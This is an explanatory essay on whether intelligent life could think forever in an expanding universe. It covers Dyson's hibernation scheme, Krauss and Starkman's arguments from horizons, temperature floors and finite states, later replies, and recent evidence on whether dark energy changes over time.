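# Krauss and Starkman's argument that life cannot last forever in an accelerating universe

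## Dyson's 1979 proposal for endless thought on finite energy

Physical eschatology is the branch of cosmology concerned with what the known laws of physics imply for the far future, including the future of life. One of its central questions is whether intelligent life must eventually run out of energy and stop. In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that it need not, because in a universe that expands and cools forever, a society could think an unlimited number of thoughts on a finite store of energy. The cosmologists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman disputed this in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), both for a universe with a cosmological constant and, on further assumptions, for any universe that expands forever. Both sides take the energy supply to be finite but disagree about how many thoughts it can support.

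Dyson's paper began as lectures at New York University in the autumn of 1978. He had searched for earlier work on the end of the universe and found only a handful of papers, which struck him as apologetic or joking. He promised that his own arguments would be "rough and simple but always quantitative".

### The expanding universe

The scale factor a(t) measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched the distances between unbound objects by time t. When a doubles, two remote galaxies end up twice as far apart, while the Earth and the Milky Way, which gravity and other forces hold together, stay the same size. Doubling a cuts the density of matter to an eighth and the density of radiation to a sixteenth, because the expansion also stretches each light wave, which lowers its energy. For the same reason, the microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe,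 cools in proportion to 1/a. Its temperature is now 2.7 K (degrees above absolute zero), and a body cannot get colder than that without a refrigerator, which takes energy to run.

A cosmological constant is an energy density of empty space that does not dilute as the universe expands. However small it is, it eventually outweighs matter and radiation if the expansion continues. The expansion then accelerates, and the scale factor a grows exponentially, doubling at fixed intervals. Galaxies recede at a speed equal to a constant times their distance, and the distance at which that speed reaches the speed of light is the horizon. Nothing that happens beyond the horizon can ever reach the observer. Krauss and Starkman put it at roughly 18 billion light years for a cosmological constant of the size that observations suggest.

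When Dyson wrote in 1979, cosmologists thought that gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe, but they did not know whether it would slow enough to reverse. Dyson looked briefly at a universe that collapses again and found no way for its inhabitants to have unlimited experience before the end. He concentrated on the open universe, which expands forever at a decreasing rate. The sky in such a universe never empties, because the number of galaxies visible to an observer grows roughly as the square of time, which by a numerical coincidence just makes up for their shrinking apparent size.

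In 1998 two teams of astronomers measuring distant exploding stars found that the universe's expansion is speeding up. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney (2002) gave that finding as their reason for re-examining Dyson's conclusions.

### What a thought costs

According to the Landauer limit, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat into surroundings at temperature T, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. This minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature and about a hundredth of that at 3 K. Reversible computation erases nothing, so the limit doesn't apply and there is no minimum amount of heat it must release. However, the machine has to stay in thermal contact with its surroundings and run ever more slowly as the heat it releases approaches zero.

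Dyson assumed that every moment of experience generates a fixed amount of entropy (disorder that has to leave the body as heat). His calculation saves energy only by lowering the temperature and does not use reversible computation. In *Survival in an older and colder universe*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in June 1998, he briefly explains that life needs signals that stand out above the noise, not any absolute quantity of energy, and that there is less noise in the cold.

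Dyson began by asking whether consciousness depends on the particular molecules in a brain or only on their arrangement. If the molecules matter, life will always need warmth and liquid water, and it will die when the galaxy's usable energy runs out. Dyson, who called himself a philosophical optimist, took as his working hypothesis that only the arrangement matters. A mind could then move into whatever body suited the conditions. His examples were a sentient computer and the black cloud from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, a swarm of charged dust grains that communicate by electromagnetic forces. He did not argue for this hypothesis, though the rest of his proposal depends on it. Krauss and Starkman grant it for the sake of argument.

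Dyson next proposes a biological scaling hypothesis. Suppose a creature is copied, quantum state by quantum state, so that every energy in the copy is λ times the energy in the original, and the copy's surroundings are at λ times the temperature. The hypothesis is that the copy is alive, has the same experiences as the original, and does everything at λ times the speed. In symbols, the Hamiltonian H, the operator that determines a quantum system's energies and how it changes in time, becomes λUHU^-1, where the unitary operator U allows for a change of material. Quantum mechanics makes this plausible. Energies set the rates at which quantum states evolve, so multiplying all the energies by λ multiplies all the rates by λ. The disturbing effect of heat depends on the ratio of energy to temperature, which stays the same.

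The hypothesis is only plausible, since Dyson conceded that no experiment could yet test it. He also cautioned that it describes a series of different snakes, each built for its own temperature, rather than one snake getting colder. A single snake would slow down exponentially as it cooled, not in proportion to its temperature, and would soon stop working.

If it holds, clock time is the wrong measure of a life. Subjective time, the number of moments of experience, is

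u = f ∫ T dt

where T is the creature's temperature and the constant f equals 1/(300 K × 1 second), so that a creature at 300 K has one moment per second. At 30 K each moment takes ten seconds. Freese and Kinney reach the same proportionality by another route: the uncertainty relation between energy and time means that a system with thermal energy kT needs at least about ħ/kT (ħ being the reduced Planck constant) to change its state, which caps the number of computations per second at a figure proportional to T.

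Dyson measured a creature's complexity, Q, by the entropy it produces per moment of subjective time. A human being gives off about 200 watts at 300 K, which works out to about 10^23 bits per moment. For the whole human species, he used 10^33 bits. Krauss and Starkman object that much of the human figure comes from bodily functions that have little to do with thinking. A smaller Q would proportionally reduce the energy needed, but it would not change whether the total is finite.

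The metabolic rate follows. Each moment costs about kTQ in heat, which is the Landauer price of Q bits apart from the factor ln 2, and the creature has fT moments per second. Multiplying the two gives

m = kfQT^2

One factor of T comes from the energy used in each moment of experience, and the other from the rate at which those moments pass. Krauss and Starkman give an example in their popular account, *The Fate of Life in the Universe* (1999). At 155 K, half the human body temperature of 310 K, an equally complex organism would think half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought would use half as much energy.

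### Why slowing down is not enough

Suppose a society lowers its temperature over time as t^-p. Its total subjective time is proportional to the integral of t^-p, which grows without limit if p is at most 1. Its total energy use is proportional to the integral of t^-2p, which stays finite if p is above 1/2. Any p above 1/2 and up to 1 would seem to allow endless thought on a finite store of energy.

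The difficulty is getting rid of waste heat, which a body in empty space can do only by radiating it. Dyson proved that the rate at which ordinary matter can radiate heat at low temperature has an upper limit proportional to N T^3, where N is the number of electrons in the radiator and T is its temperature. This differs from the textbook T^4 law because that law applies to opaque objects, while the best radiator at very low temperatures is a gas so thin that light escapes from all of it. Krauss and Starkman say that emitting neutrinos or gravitational waves instead does not help, because those emissions drop even faster as the temperature falls.

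Heat production therefore falls as T^2, while the capacity to get rid of heat falls as T^3. Halving the temperature cuts a society's heat production to a quarter but its capacity to shed heat to an eighth. Below a certain temperature, proportional to Q/N, the society cannot keep itself cool. Dyson estimated Q/N at 10^-9 for present humanity, counting all the electrons in the biosphere, and expected the ratio to rise as societies grew more sophisticated. A society cannot reduce the ratio to zero, because its supply of matter limits N and a mind requires some minimum Q. The lowest working temperature sets a lowest metabolic rate, and at a constant rate of use any finite store of energy runs out, which Dyson called a "sad conclusion".

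### Hibernation

His way out was to let the society sleep while its radiator keeps working. During sleep the living part cools well below the radiator and its metabolism practically stops, but the radiator stays at temperature T and goes on shedding the heat from the last waking spell. If the society is awake for a fraction g of the time, in cycles short enough that T barely changes within any one of them, then

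u = f ∫ gT dt, and the average metabolic rate is kfQgT^2.

If g is proportional to T, average heat production falls as T^3. The radiator's maximum output falls at the same rate, so there is no longer a minimum temperature. If T = T_0 (t/t_0)^-p and g = T/T_0, where t_0 is the present age of the universe and T_0 is the starting temperature, the rate of experience falls as t^-2p and the rate of energy use as t^-3p. Subjective time is then infinite if p ≤ 1/2 and total energy use is finite if p > 1/3, so both conditions hold when 1/3 < p ≤ 1/2.

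Take p = 0.4. The rate of experience falls as t^-0.8, so total subjective time grows as t^0.2, which is very slow but has no ceiling. Energy use falls as t^-1.2, and its integral from now to eternity converges to 5t_0 times the starting power. In other words, the society needs as much energy as it would burn in five times the present age of the universe if it never slowed down at all. Starting at 300 K and fully awake, it would fare like this:

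| Clock time | Temperature | Fraction of time awake | Average power, relative to start | Subjective time since start | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t_0 | 300 K | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 32 t_0 | 75 K | 1/4 | 1/64 | 5 t_0 | 50% |
| 1,024 t_0 | 19 K | 1/16 | 1/4,096 | 15 t_0 | 25% |
| 32,768 t_0 | 4.7 K | 1/64 | 1/262,144 | 35 t_0 | 12.5% |

One unit of subjective time here is the experience the society would have at its starting pace over a period equal to the universe's present age. Each stage lasts 32 times as long as the one before and yields twice as many moments while using half as much energy. The sequence never has to stop, because the energy store shrinks but never reaches zero.

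Dyson worked out the case p = 3/8, in which subjective time grows as t^(1/4) and the total energy used is 8t_0 times the starting power. He calculated that a society as complex as present humanity would need about 6 × 10^30 joules to run forever from now on, or "about as much energy as the sun radiates in eight hours". The figure is small because it covers only the metabolism of some ten billion bodies, with no industry and no losses in storage. He estimated that a single galaxy could support a far more complex society forever on its finite supply of energy.

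A thinker with a finite memory would have to keep forgetting, and Dyson found this kind of immortality "highly unsatisfactory". A digital memory built from a finite number of atoms must fill up, so he proposed storing records in continuous quantities, such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, more digits of such an angle become measurable. Capacity therefore grows with the logarithm of time, which allows permanent new knowledge to accumulate without end, but very slowly. He later based a wider defence on analog forms of life. He also calculated that distant societies could stay in radio contact forever on finite energy.

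Dyson offered no design for any part of the scheme. He said he did not know whether anything could do the work of a nerve, an eye or a brain in extreme cold. He also assumed that the proton never decays, since otherwise all matter would eventually turn into radiation. He claimed that the known laws of physics do not obviously rule the scheme out, and his arithmetic is correct given the scaling hypothesis and his limit on radiation.

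The society also needs somewhere colder to send its heat, so it cannot cool faster than its surroundings. If the background temperature falls as t^-q, p must be smaller than q. Freese and Kinney give q = 2/3 for a universe in which matter dominates and slows the expansion, which leaves the whole range up to p = 1/2 available. In Dyson's open universe, the scale factor a eventually grows in proportion to t, and q approaches 1. The scheme fails if the background stops cooling. In the June 1998 Web of Stories interview, Dyson still thought the observations pointed to an open universe, one that would "continue to expand for ever" and cool as it expanded.

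## Krauss and Starkman's case that all thought must end

Krauss and Starkman started from the supernova measurements of 1998, which suggested that the universe would not keep cooling as Dyson's scheme requires. They argue that thought must end if a cosmological constant drives the expansion, because a horizon limits the energy within reach and a minimum temperature means that every thought uses at least a fixed amount of it. They also argue, more generally, that thought must end in any universe that expands forever, because no society can collect unlimited energy and because hibernation and computation both eventually break down.

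### The horizon

With a cosmological constant of the observed size, the scale factor grows about 5,000-fold every 150 billion years. Galaxies that gravity does not hold near the Milky Way drift towards the horizon, and their light grows redder and fainter, with no definite moment at which they disappear. The smallest stars will still be shining after a little more than two trillion years, but by then the expansion will have stretched the light of everything outside the local supercluster (the loose collection of galaxies around the Milky Way) by a factor of more than 10^53. Even the most energetic gamma ray would then have a wavelength longer than the width of the region inside the horizon, so nobody could detect it.

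Krauss and Starkman assumed that the supercluster would stay together out to about 30 million light years. Nagamine and Loeb, in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, simulated the nearby universe and found that only the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way, the Andromeda galaxy and their small companions, will remain bound by gravity. The Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies, will cross the horizon in about 88 billion years. Krauss and Starkman also made the supercluster's radius ten times too small when they converted it to metres. With the correct radius, an object at its edge would reach the horizon distance in roughly 110 billion years, not 150 billion. Neither correction weakens the argument, which only needs the reachable region to be finite.

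Whatever has crossed the horizon can't supply energy or information, so a society can use at most what it can see today. This is true of any expansion that accelerates forever, even one not driven by a cosmological constant. Dyson could accept this, since he had assumed a finite supply of energy from the start.

### Collecting energy without a cosmological constant

If the expansion does not accelerate, the energy inside the horizon may grow without limit, but the difficulty is gathering it. Krauss and Starkman imagine a society that builds machines to mine the universe, and ask whether the machines can gather energy fast enough as their fuel thins out.

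Suppose the density of the dominant form of energy in the universe falls as a^-n_dom, where a is the scale factor. The exponent is 3 for matter, 4 for radiation and 2 for the curvature of space, which affects the expansion as an energy thinning at that rate would. The scale factor then grows as t^(2/n_dom). The energy that the society collects has its own exponent, n_coll, which cannot be smaller than n_dom, because energy that thinned more slowly would eventually dominate. The density of the collected energy therefore falls as t^(-2n_coll/n_dom), at least as fast as t^-2.

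Now let the volume that each kilogram of machinery can sweep per year grow as t^d. Multiplying volume by density, each kilogram collects energy at a rate proportional to t^(d - 2n_coll/n_dom). Added up over all future time, this is infinite only if the exponent is -1 or higher, which gives the condition

d ≥ 2n_coll/n_dom − 1

The right-hand side is never less than 1. Building more machines does not help, even if, as Krauss and Starkman assume, the society turns all its energy into new machines and running them takes no energy. If a kilogram of machinery can only ever collect a finite amount of energy, the fleet eventually stops growing. In Dyson's open universe, where curvature eventually dominates, d must be at least 2 for matter and 3 for radiation.

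A force has to pull matter at rest to the machine. Short-range forces have limited reach, so with them d is at most 0. Electric forces reach further, but positive and negative charges cancel out over large distances. That leaves gravity, but a clump of matter pulls in its surroundings only where the average density is high enough to halt the expansion locally. In almost every ever-expanding universe, the clumps eventually stop growing. The exception is a universe balanced exactly between endless expansion and collapse, where larger and larger structures may keep forming. In their Scientific American article, Krauss and Starkman say that after about 10^33 years most of the accessible matter in such a universe would collapse into black holes, along with any living things. Chasing matter is no better, because the expansion slows moving machines and they need energy to keep up their speed.

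Radiation reaches a collector at the speed of light, so the collector's area limits how much it can catch. The best collector Krauss and Starkman could think of has an area that grows as the square of its mass, as a black hole's does. Its energy E increases at a rate proportional to E^2 t^(-8/n_dom). A bigger collector grows faster, but the radiation thins so quickly that the total energy collected stays finite unless the collector starts above a critical mass, which they put at roughly ten thousand times the mass of the visible universe.

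Cosmic strings are hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe. They thin out more slowly than matter because each metre of string keeps its energy as space expands, and for them d need only be 1. Strings do not fall into a machine, so a society would have to cut one and extract energy from the loose ends. But if a string can be cut, it will also break naturally, because pairs of black holes will appear along it and consume it. This destruction is eventually exponential, while the length of string in view grows only as a power of time, so the society would get a finite amount of energy.

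Krauss and Starkman apply the same reasoning to information. The density of entropy in the universe falls as 1/a^3, just as the density of matter does, so they conclude that a society can gather only a finite number of bits.

In the mining argument, Krauss and Starkman survey known energy sources and roughly estimate how each scales. This does not prove that no other source could work, and they themselves write that the answer "appears to be no". One source they left out is uneven expansion. In *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, Barrow and Hervik studied open universes that expand at slightly different rates in different directions. Light travelling in different directions then cools at different rates, and a machine could run on the temperature differences. They found that without a cosmological constant, the information a civilisation could process this way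 has no upper limit, however slight the unevenness.

But Barrow and Hervik calculate the total over a region that expands with the universe. A machine of fixed size would fill a share of that region that shrinks as 1/a^3, faster than their condition on the machine's efficiency allows. Their result weakens the claim that usable energy must run out, but does not show that a society with finite materials could collect enough of it to think forever.

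### The temperature floor

A cosmological constant also stops the universe from cooling indefinitely. A particle detector in otherwise empty space would register faint thermal radiation that seems to come from the horizon. Its temperature, the de Sitter temperature, depends only on the distance R_H to the horizon:

T_dS = ħc / (2πkR_H)

For a horizon at 18 billion light years, the de Sitter temperature is about 2 × 10^-30 K. The microwave background will cool below that in a little over a trillion years, and the surroundings will then stay at the de Sitter temperature. Krauss and Starkman credit the cosmologists J. Richard Gott, John Barrow and Frank Tipler with noticing independently that this constant temperature would defeat Dyson's plan.

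In Dyson's hibernation formula, a society uses energy at an average rate of kfQgT^2 and gains experience at a rate of fgT. Dividing the first by the second gives the energy cost of one moment of experience, kQT. The fraction of time awake, g, cancels out, so longer sleep does not make a moment any cheaper. Only a lower temperature does, and the temperature cannot go below T_dS. A society that has u moments of experience must therefore use a total energy of

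E ≥ kQ × T_dS × u

Endless experience would need infinite energy. A refrigerator could keep the society colder than its surroundings, but the energy needed to pump out the heat would cancel the energy saved by running colder.

Suppose a society converts one kilogram of matter wholly into energy, which yields 9 × 10^16 joules. If the complexity Q of a human being is 10^23, as Dyson estimated, a human-level mind at the de Sitter temperature needs at least 3 × 10^-30 joules for each moment, equivalent to a second of ordinary human experience. The kilogram could therefore sustain one such mind for at most about 3 × 10^46 moments, or 10^39 years of experience, compared with roughly ten million years if the same mind ran at 300 K. At the de Sitter temperature, however, each second of experience would take more than 10^24 years of physical time.

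The de Sitter radiation never runs out, but it can't be used as fuel, because an engine needs a difference in temperature and everything around it is equally cold. A colder body would absorb heat from the radiation, but cooling the body takes more energy than the heat can give back. In their Scientific American article, Krauss and Starkman add that the radiation belongs to the vacuum, which is already in its lowest energy state and has no energy to give up.

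That last point may be too strong. In *The Price of Curiosity*, Aalsma and Sybesma (2021) confirm that an observer normally gains no energy, because equal amounts of radiation flow in and out. They then use a simplified, two-dimensional model of gravity to study an observer who collects the incoming radiation and lets none escape. Energy builds up, but a singularity also forms, and the observer eventually runs into it.

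The temperature floor is the strongest part of the case against Dyson. Even Freese and Kinney, who reject the general claim, agree that all life must end in a universe with a cosmological constant. The energy bound, however, assumes, as Dyson did, that every moment of experience produces a fixed amount of entropy. A mind that used only reversible computation would not produce that entropy. Ruling out such a mind requires either a further argument about finite memory or a limit on computation like the one Krauss and Starkman later derived from the horizon in *Universal Limits on Computation*.

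### Alarm clocks and lost contact

Krauss and Starkman then argue that hibernation would fail even without a cosmological constant. A sleeping society needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and gives off heat. If the clock obeys Dyson's scaling hypothesis, it has a minimum working temperature, as a living creature does.

In their Scientific American article, Krauss and Starkman describe an alarm clock made of two small balls that roll towards each other and ring a bell when they collide. The longer the sleep, the more slowly the balls must start. Eventually they move so slowly that the uncertainty principle, which prevents anyone from fixing both the position and the speed of a ball exactly, makes the collision unreliable. Krauss and Starkman concede that other designs might stay above this quantum limit, but say nobody has proposed a mechanism that could keep waking a sleeper forever on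 finite energy.

Later work on clocks supports the premise that timekeeping requires dissipation, but not the conclusion that the total dissipation must be infinite. Meier, Minoguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Precision is not limited by the second law of thermodynamics*, modelled a clock in which a quantum excitation travels around a ring and produces one tick per lap. Every tick generates some entropy, but the clock's precision can grow exponentially with that entropy, so an accurate clock need not generate much of it. Izumida (2026), in *Universal Thermodynamic Law Governing Stochastic Pendulum Clocks*, found that pendulum clocks can also beat the usual trade-off between precision and entropy by an arbitrarily large margin.

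*Entropic costs of the quantum-to-classical transition in a microscopic clock* (Wadhia, Meier and colleagues, 2025) describes a clock that counts single electric charges as they hop through a tiny semiconductor device. Recording the ticks produced about a billion times as much entropy as generating them. Something has to read an alarm for it to wake anyone, so the entropy produced by reading it is unavoidable.

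Even so, the energy needed to produce a given amount of entropy falls in proportion to the temperature. Suppose the society makes each sleep longer than the last by a fixed percentage, while its temperature falls as a power of time. The temperature then drops by a fixed percentage from one alarm to the next. If each alarm produces the same entropy, the energies they use form a geometric series with a finite sum. A finite amount of energy can therefore power an endless series of alarms as long as the surroundings keep cooling. With a cosmological constant, the surroundings stop cooling and the sum becomes infinite.

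Breakdowns are harder to deal with. A society has a finite number of particles from which to build clocks and spares, and Krauss and Starkman argue that random or quantum fluctuations must eventually break all of these, and the sleepers too, while nobody is awake to make repairs. Failure is certain in the long run if the chance of a fatal breakdown per year stays above some fixed value, however small, but not if that chance falls quickly enough as the society cools. Krauss and Starkman do not calculate the rate, so their objection is plausible but unproven.

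The society also gradually loses thermal contact with its surroundings. The expansion thins out the microwave background so quickly that any particle will only ever absorb a finite number of background photons, and after some point it will probably never encounter another. Emitting heat becomes difficult too. At 10^-13 K, the typical wavelength of thermal radiation is about 30 million kilometres. Dyson's formula for the best possible radiator no longer applies once the wavelength is much larger than the radiator, or once the available heat is too small to raise the radiator from one quantum energy level to the next. The radiator would have to grow along with the universe, which Krauss and Starkman say "presents its own challenges" but do not show to be impossible.

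### Finite memory and finite states

Dyson's scaling hypothesis rules out any improvement in how minds work, so Krauss and Starkman also consider minds that use reversible computation. Such a mind would need thermal contact, which they believe it will lose, and it could never erase any information.

But a society with a finite number of particles has a finite memory, so it must eventually erase old data to make room for new. Without erasing anything, it can only rearrange the data it already has. A memory of n bits has 2^n possible states, so the society's thoughts must eventually repeat. Krauss and Starkman allow that this might be a kind of nirvana but do not count it as life. That is a judgement about what counts as life, although the repetition itself follows from the finite number of states.

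The need to erase does not refute Dyson by itself, because his metabolic formula already includes roughly the Landauer energy for every bit. As long as the temperature keeps falling, the energy per bit falls too, and an infinite number of erasures can require only a finite amount of energy. Krauss and Starkman acknowledge that this depends on whether a society can radiate heat fast enough to keep cooling. They report that even in the best case the radiating system would have to become less dense as the universe expands. But they leave the calculation out of the paper because, they argue, a more general argument makes it unnecessary.

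Krauss and Starkman's general argument is that a finite system has too few energy levels to compute forever. A quantum system confined to a finite space can have only certain energies, called levels, and it drops to a lower level whenever it computes something and gives off heat. An infinite number of computations would therefore need an infinite number of levels. These could fit into a finite range of energy only if they got ever closer together towards the bottom, and Krauss and Starkman say that no finite system has levels like that.

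This is sound for a system of fixed size, but a larger system has more closely spaced levels, and the argument does not rule out a society that spreads out as the universe expands. Krauss later wrote in *The Illusion of Immortality in a Physical Universe*, an essay for the magazine Creative Nonfiction, that a civilisation could go on thinking if the spacing between its energy levels somehow decreased with time. Freese and Kinney argue that this can happen wherever the horizon keeps growing, because new states of lower energy keep becoming available. They call their argument speculative and are unsure whether such a system still counts as finite. They agree that in an accelerating universe the system's memory would remain finite.

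The general claim therefore assumes that a thinking system cannot keep growing in size, which Krauss and Starkman do not establish. They softened their wording between the two versions of the paper. In the abstract of the 1999 preprint, they wrote "We find" that the result is far more general than the case of a cosmological constant. In the published abstract, they changed this to "We argue" and added the premise that quantum mechanics ultimately governs consciousness.

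### Time scales and loopholes

Krauss and Starkman estimate that the energy within reach could support creatures with a metabolism like ours for more than 10^50 years, and that the physical limits on a civilisation's lifetime are 10^50 to 10^100 years or beyond, depending on the cosmology and the biology. The death of the stars and the possible decay of matter would become problems much sooner. They suggest that their limits may be of more philosophical than practical interest.

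Krauss and Starkman leave open one possible escape, because all their arguments set aside strong gravitational effects. These effects might let life or information cross a horizon, for instance through a wormhole (a shortcut between distant regions of space) or into an artificially created "baby universe". They regard these possibilities as vastly more speculative than anything else in their paper.

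## Replies from Dyson, the extropians and cosmologists

After reading their paper, Dyson argued with Krauss and Starkman by email for two years and eventually conceded part of their case. Other critics questioned whether breakdowns are inevitable, whether dark energy (whatever is driving the acceleration) is really constant, and whether a civilisation is limited to the matter near it. Several of these replies weaken the general claim that life must end in any universe that expands forever, but none overturns the narrower claim about a universe with a cosmological constant. Recent observations raise some doubt about whether our universe has one.

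### Analog life

In the abstract of *Life in the Universe*, a 1999 talk at NASA Goddard, Dyson suggested that he disagreed with Krauss and Starkman because they had different ideas of what life is. All three define it as a material system that acquires, stores, processes and uses information to organise its activities, but Dyson took life to be analog, while his critics took it to be digital. A digital system keeps information in separate states, as a CD does, and an analog system keeps it in quantities that vary continuously, like the groove of a vinyl record.

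Dyson gave his full reply in *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001). He accepted that the argument from finite states holds for any digital system, such as a mind uploaded to a silicon computer, and for any system that stores its information in a fixed volume. Such a system has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next one up. Once the temperature is far below that gap, the system can no longer emit or absorb energy. It may still hold information but can't process it, so by Dyson's definition it is dead.

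Dyson's analog example is Hoyle's black cloud. Even after every dust grain has cooled to its lowest internal energy, the grains still move at random, and this motion sets the cloud's temperature T. The electric and gravitational energies between grains fall in inverse proportion to distance, so the cloud has to expand as it cools, with its size R growing as 1/T. Dyson states that the number of quantum states open to each grain then grows as R^(3/2). In three-dimensional space, this number scales as the cube of the room a grain has to move in times its typical momentum. The room grows as R and the momentum falls as R^(-1/2), so their product grows as R^(1/2) and its cube as R^(3/2).

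A cloud with a fixed number of grains therefore keeps gaining states, and no fixed energy gap stops it. Its memory grows slowly, because capacity in bits is the logarithm of the number of states. Each doubling of the cloud's size adds one and a half bits per grain.

Dyson's reply is a good answer to the argument from finite states, which removes one support for the general claim. Krauss and Starkman had themselves noticed that a system might escape the limit on states by growing along with the universe. But the reply does not show that a cloud could live forever, because Dyson did not work out how such a thin creature would keep time or repair itself.

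The reply fails if there is a cosmological constant. The cloud can't usefully cool below the de Sitter temperature, and the accelerating expansion would pull it apart if it grew too large for its own forces to hold together. Freese and Kinney point out that the horizon also sets a minimum energy for any quantum state inside it. If the horizon stays at a fixed distance, that minimum never falls, and they agree that the argument from finite states is then valid. An analog mind that produces entropy must also dissipate at least kQT of energy for each moment, just as a digital one does.

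Krauss later adopted Dyson's terms "analog" and "digital" in his essay for Creative Nonfiction. He called a civilisation digital if it loses energy in lumps that stay significant compared with the energy it has left, and analog if the lumps keep shrinking until the loss is effectively continuous. He described the debate as unsettled and said Dyson still hoped that somebody could devise an analog system that would last forever. Only the general claim remained in dispute, since the temperature floor is the same for analog and digital minds.

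### Backup copies

Krauss and Starkman also argue that random breakdowns must eventually destroy every alarm clock and every sleeper. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculated how many spares it would take to avoid this. Suppose each copy has a probability μ of being destroyed in any given period, independently of the others, and the survivors quickly replace any that are lost. The chance of losing all N copies in the same period is μ^N, so the probability of surviving forever is the product, over all future periods t, of

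1 − μ^N(t)

If the number of copies, N, stays constant, the society has the same chance below 1 of surviving each period, so its chance of surviving forever is zero. Sandberg and Armstrong proved that this chance can stay above zero if N grows logarithmically. They set N(t) = log_a t, with a between 1 and 1/μ, where μ is each copy's chance of destruction per period. The society's risk per period then falls faster than 1/t, and the risks over all future time add up to a finite total. For example, if μ is 10% and a is 5, the society needs 9 copies after a million periods and 72 after 10^50.

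The copies do not have to be completely independent. Logarithmic growth is still enough if a fixed fraction of them always share the same fate. But the scheme fails if a danger threatens every copy at once and never diminishes. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such dangers to dominate in practice, and they call the possible decay of matter the ultimate one.

Logarithmic growth is slow but unlimited, so the society would eventually need more matter than any finite supply contains. Sandberg and Armstrong acknowledge that in an accelerating universe the remaining galaxies move out of reach and the number of copies stops growing. Failure is then certain eventually, as Krauss and Starkman said, but it could take a very long time. A hundred independent copies, each with a 10% risk per period, would last about 10^100 periods on average.

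The calculation also leaves out the energy needed for repairs. If breakdowns happen at a constant rate and each repair produces a fixed amount of entropy, the energy used for repairs each year falls only as fast as the temperature. In Dyson's scheme the temperature falls no faster than t^(-1/2), so the total energy needed would be infinite. Backups can save his society only if breakdowns also become rarer as it cools. Cooling suppresses failures caused by heat, but it does not stop those caused by quantum tunnelling.

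The backup result alone therefore refutes neither claim. It would answer the objection about broken alarm clocks if a society could keep gathering matter forever, but Krauss and Starkman's mining argument is meant to rule that out.

### Dark energy that changes

Freese and Kinney questioned whether dark energy is constant. Cosmologists describe it by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1 exactly, and any value below −1/3 makes the expansion accelerate. Freese and Kinney found that if w is constant and even slightly above −1, the distance to the horizon grows in proportion to time, and the horizon's temperature falls as 1/t. This is faster than Dyson's society has to cool, which is as t^-p with p between 1/3 and 1/2, so the horizon's radiation never prevents the society from cooling. By Dyson's rules, it could think forever on a finite store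 of energy even though the expansion never stops accelerating.

They also examined quintessence, a form of dark energy whose density changes as a field φ slowly changes in value. If the field's energy is proportional to φ^n, with n negative, the horizon's temperature falls as t^-q, where

q = |n| / (4 + |n|)

Dyson's scheme works only if q is above 1/3, which requires n below −2. When n is −4, q is 1/2 and almost all of Dyson's range is available. When n is −1, q is 1/5 and the universe cools too slowly for his scheme to work.

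Barrow and Hervik are more pessimistic about quintessence. They expect information processing to die out if a stable form of quintessence keeps the expansion accelerating, because the acceleration smooths away the uneven expansion that would power their machines. This is compatible with Freese and Kinney's finding, because their society lives on stored energy and does not need uneven expansion. Barrow and Hervik's main result also requires space to be infinite. If space closes up on itself, universes of the type they studied must expand evenly, which leaves no temperature differences to exploit.

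Both papers accept the narrow claim but count against the general one, since they describe ever-expanding universes in which at least one of Krauss and Starkman's obstacles disappears. Freese and Kinney also checked whether quantum computers would let life last forever despite a cosmological constant. On their most optimistic estimate, a quantum computer would reduce a mind's complexity Q to its logarithm, from 10^23 to about 76 for a human. That would allow vastly more thoughts, but still a finite number.

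### The evidence since 2024

Before 2024 the observations seemed consistent with a cosmological constant. The main challenge has come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey at a telescope in Arizona. DESI's 2025 results used 14 million galaxies to measure how fast the universe has expanded at different times. These results, combined with data on the microwave background and supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey, were inconsistent with a cosmological constant at 4.2 sigma. Sigma measures how far a result lies from what chance alone would normally produce, and physicists usually require 5 sigma to claim a discovery.

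Lahav and Shah (2026) report in *ΛCDM in a courtroom* that better supernova measurements have since weakened the evidence to between 3.2 and 3.4 sigma. At 3.3 sigma, random error would produce a disagreement this large about once in a thousand tries. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) compares three supernova catalogues. Combined with the other data, they used to give 2.8, 3.8 and 4.2 sigma, but after recalibration they all give 3.2 or 3.3. DESI and the microwave background give 3.1 sigma without any supernovae, so the disagreement does not come from supernovae alone.

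Lahav and Shah give several reasons for caution:

- In one analysis, a result of 3.2 sigma translated into odds of only about 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy.
- If w is treated as a constant, the data put it at −0.971, give or take 0.021, which would be a coincidence if dark energy were really changing.
- The best-fitting models have w below −1 in the past, so that dark energy grew denser before it began to thin out. The simplest quintessence models do not allow this.
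- A modest error in estimates of how much the first stars and galaxies fogged the microwave background could remove the preference for change.

A cosmological constant, however, requires neutrinos to be lighter than laboratory experiments allow, and dark energy that changes over time eases that conflict. Lahav and Shah's verdict is "Not Proven".

Other astronomers take clearer sides. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by DESI's result. The Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou told Schilling he was more confident that the DESI team's interpretation was wrong than the team was that its result was not a fluke. Two more surveys reported results in the autumn of 2026. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, describes a supernova catalogue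 that adds to the evidence that dark energy is changing. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey don't quite fit the standard theory either.

More supernovae should settle whether dark energy changes over time. *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026) cites a projection that DESI and the microwave background alone will reach only 3.9 sigma, even after DESI's planned extension. The Rubin Observatory in Chile will observe far more supernovae than astronomers have recorded so far. Lahav and Shah think three years of its data would probably be enough for 5 sigma, if the best estimates don't change.

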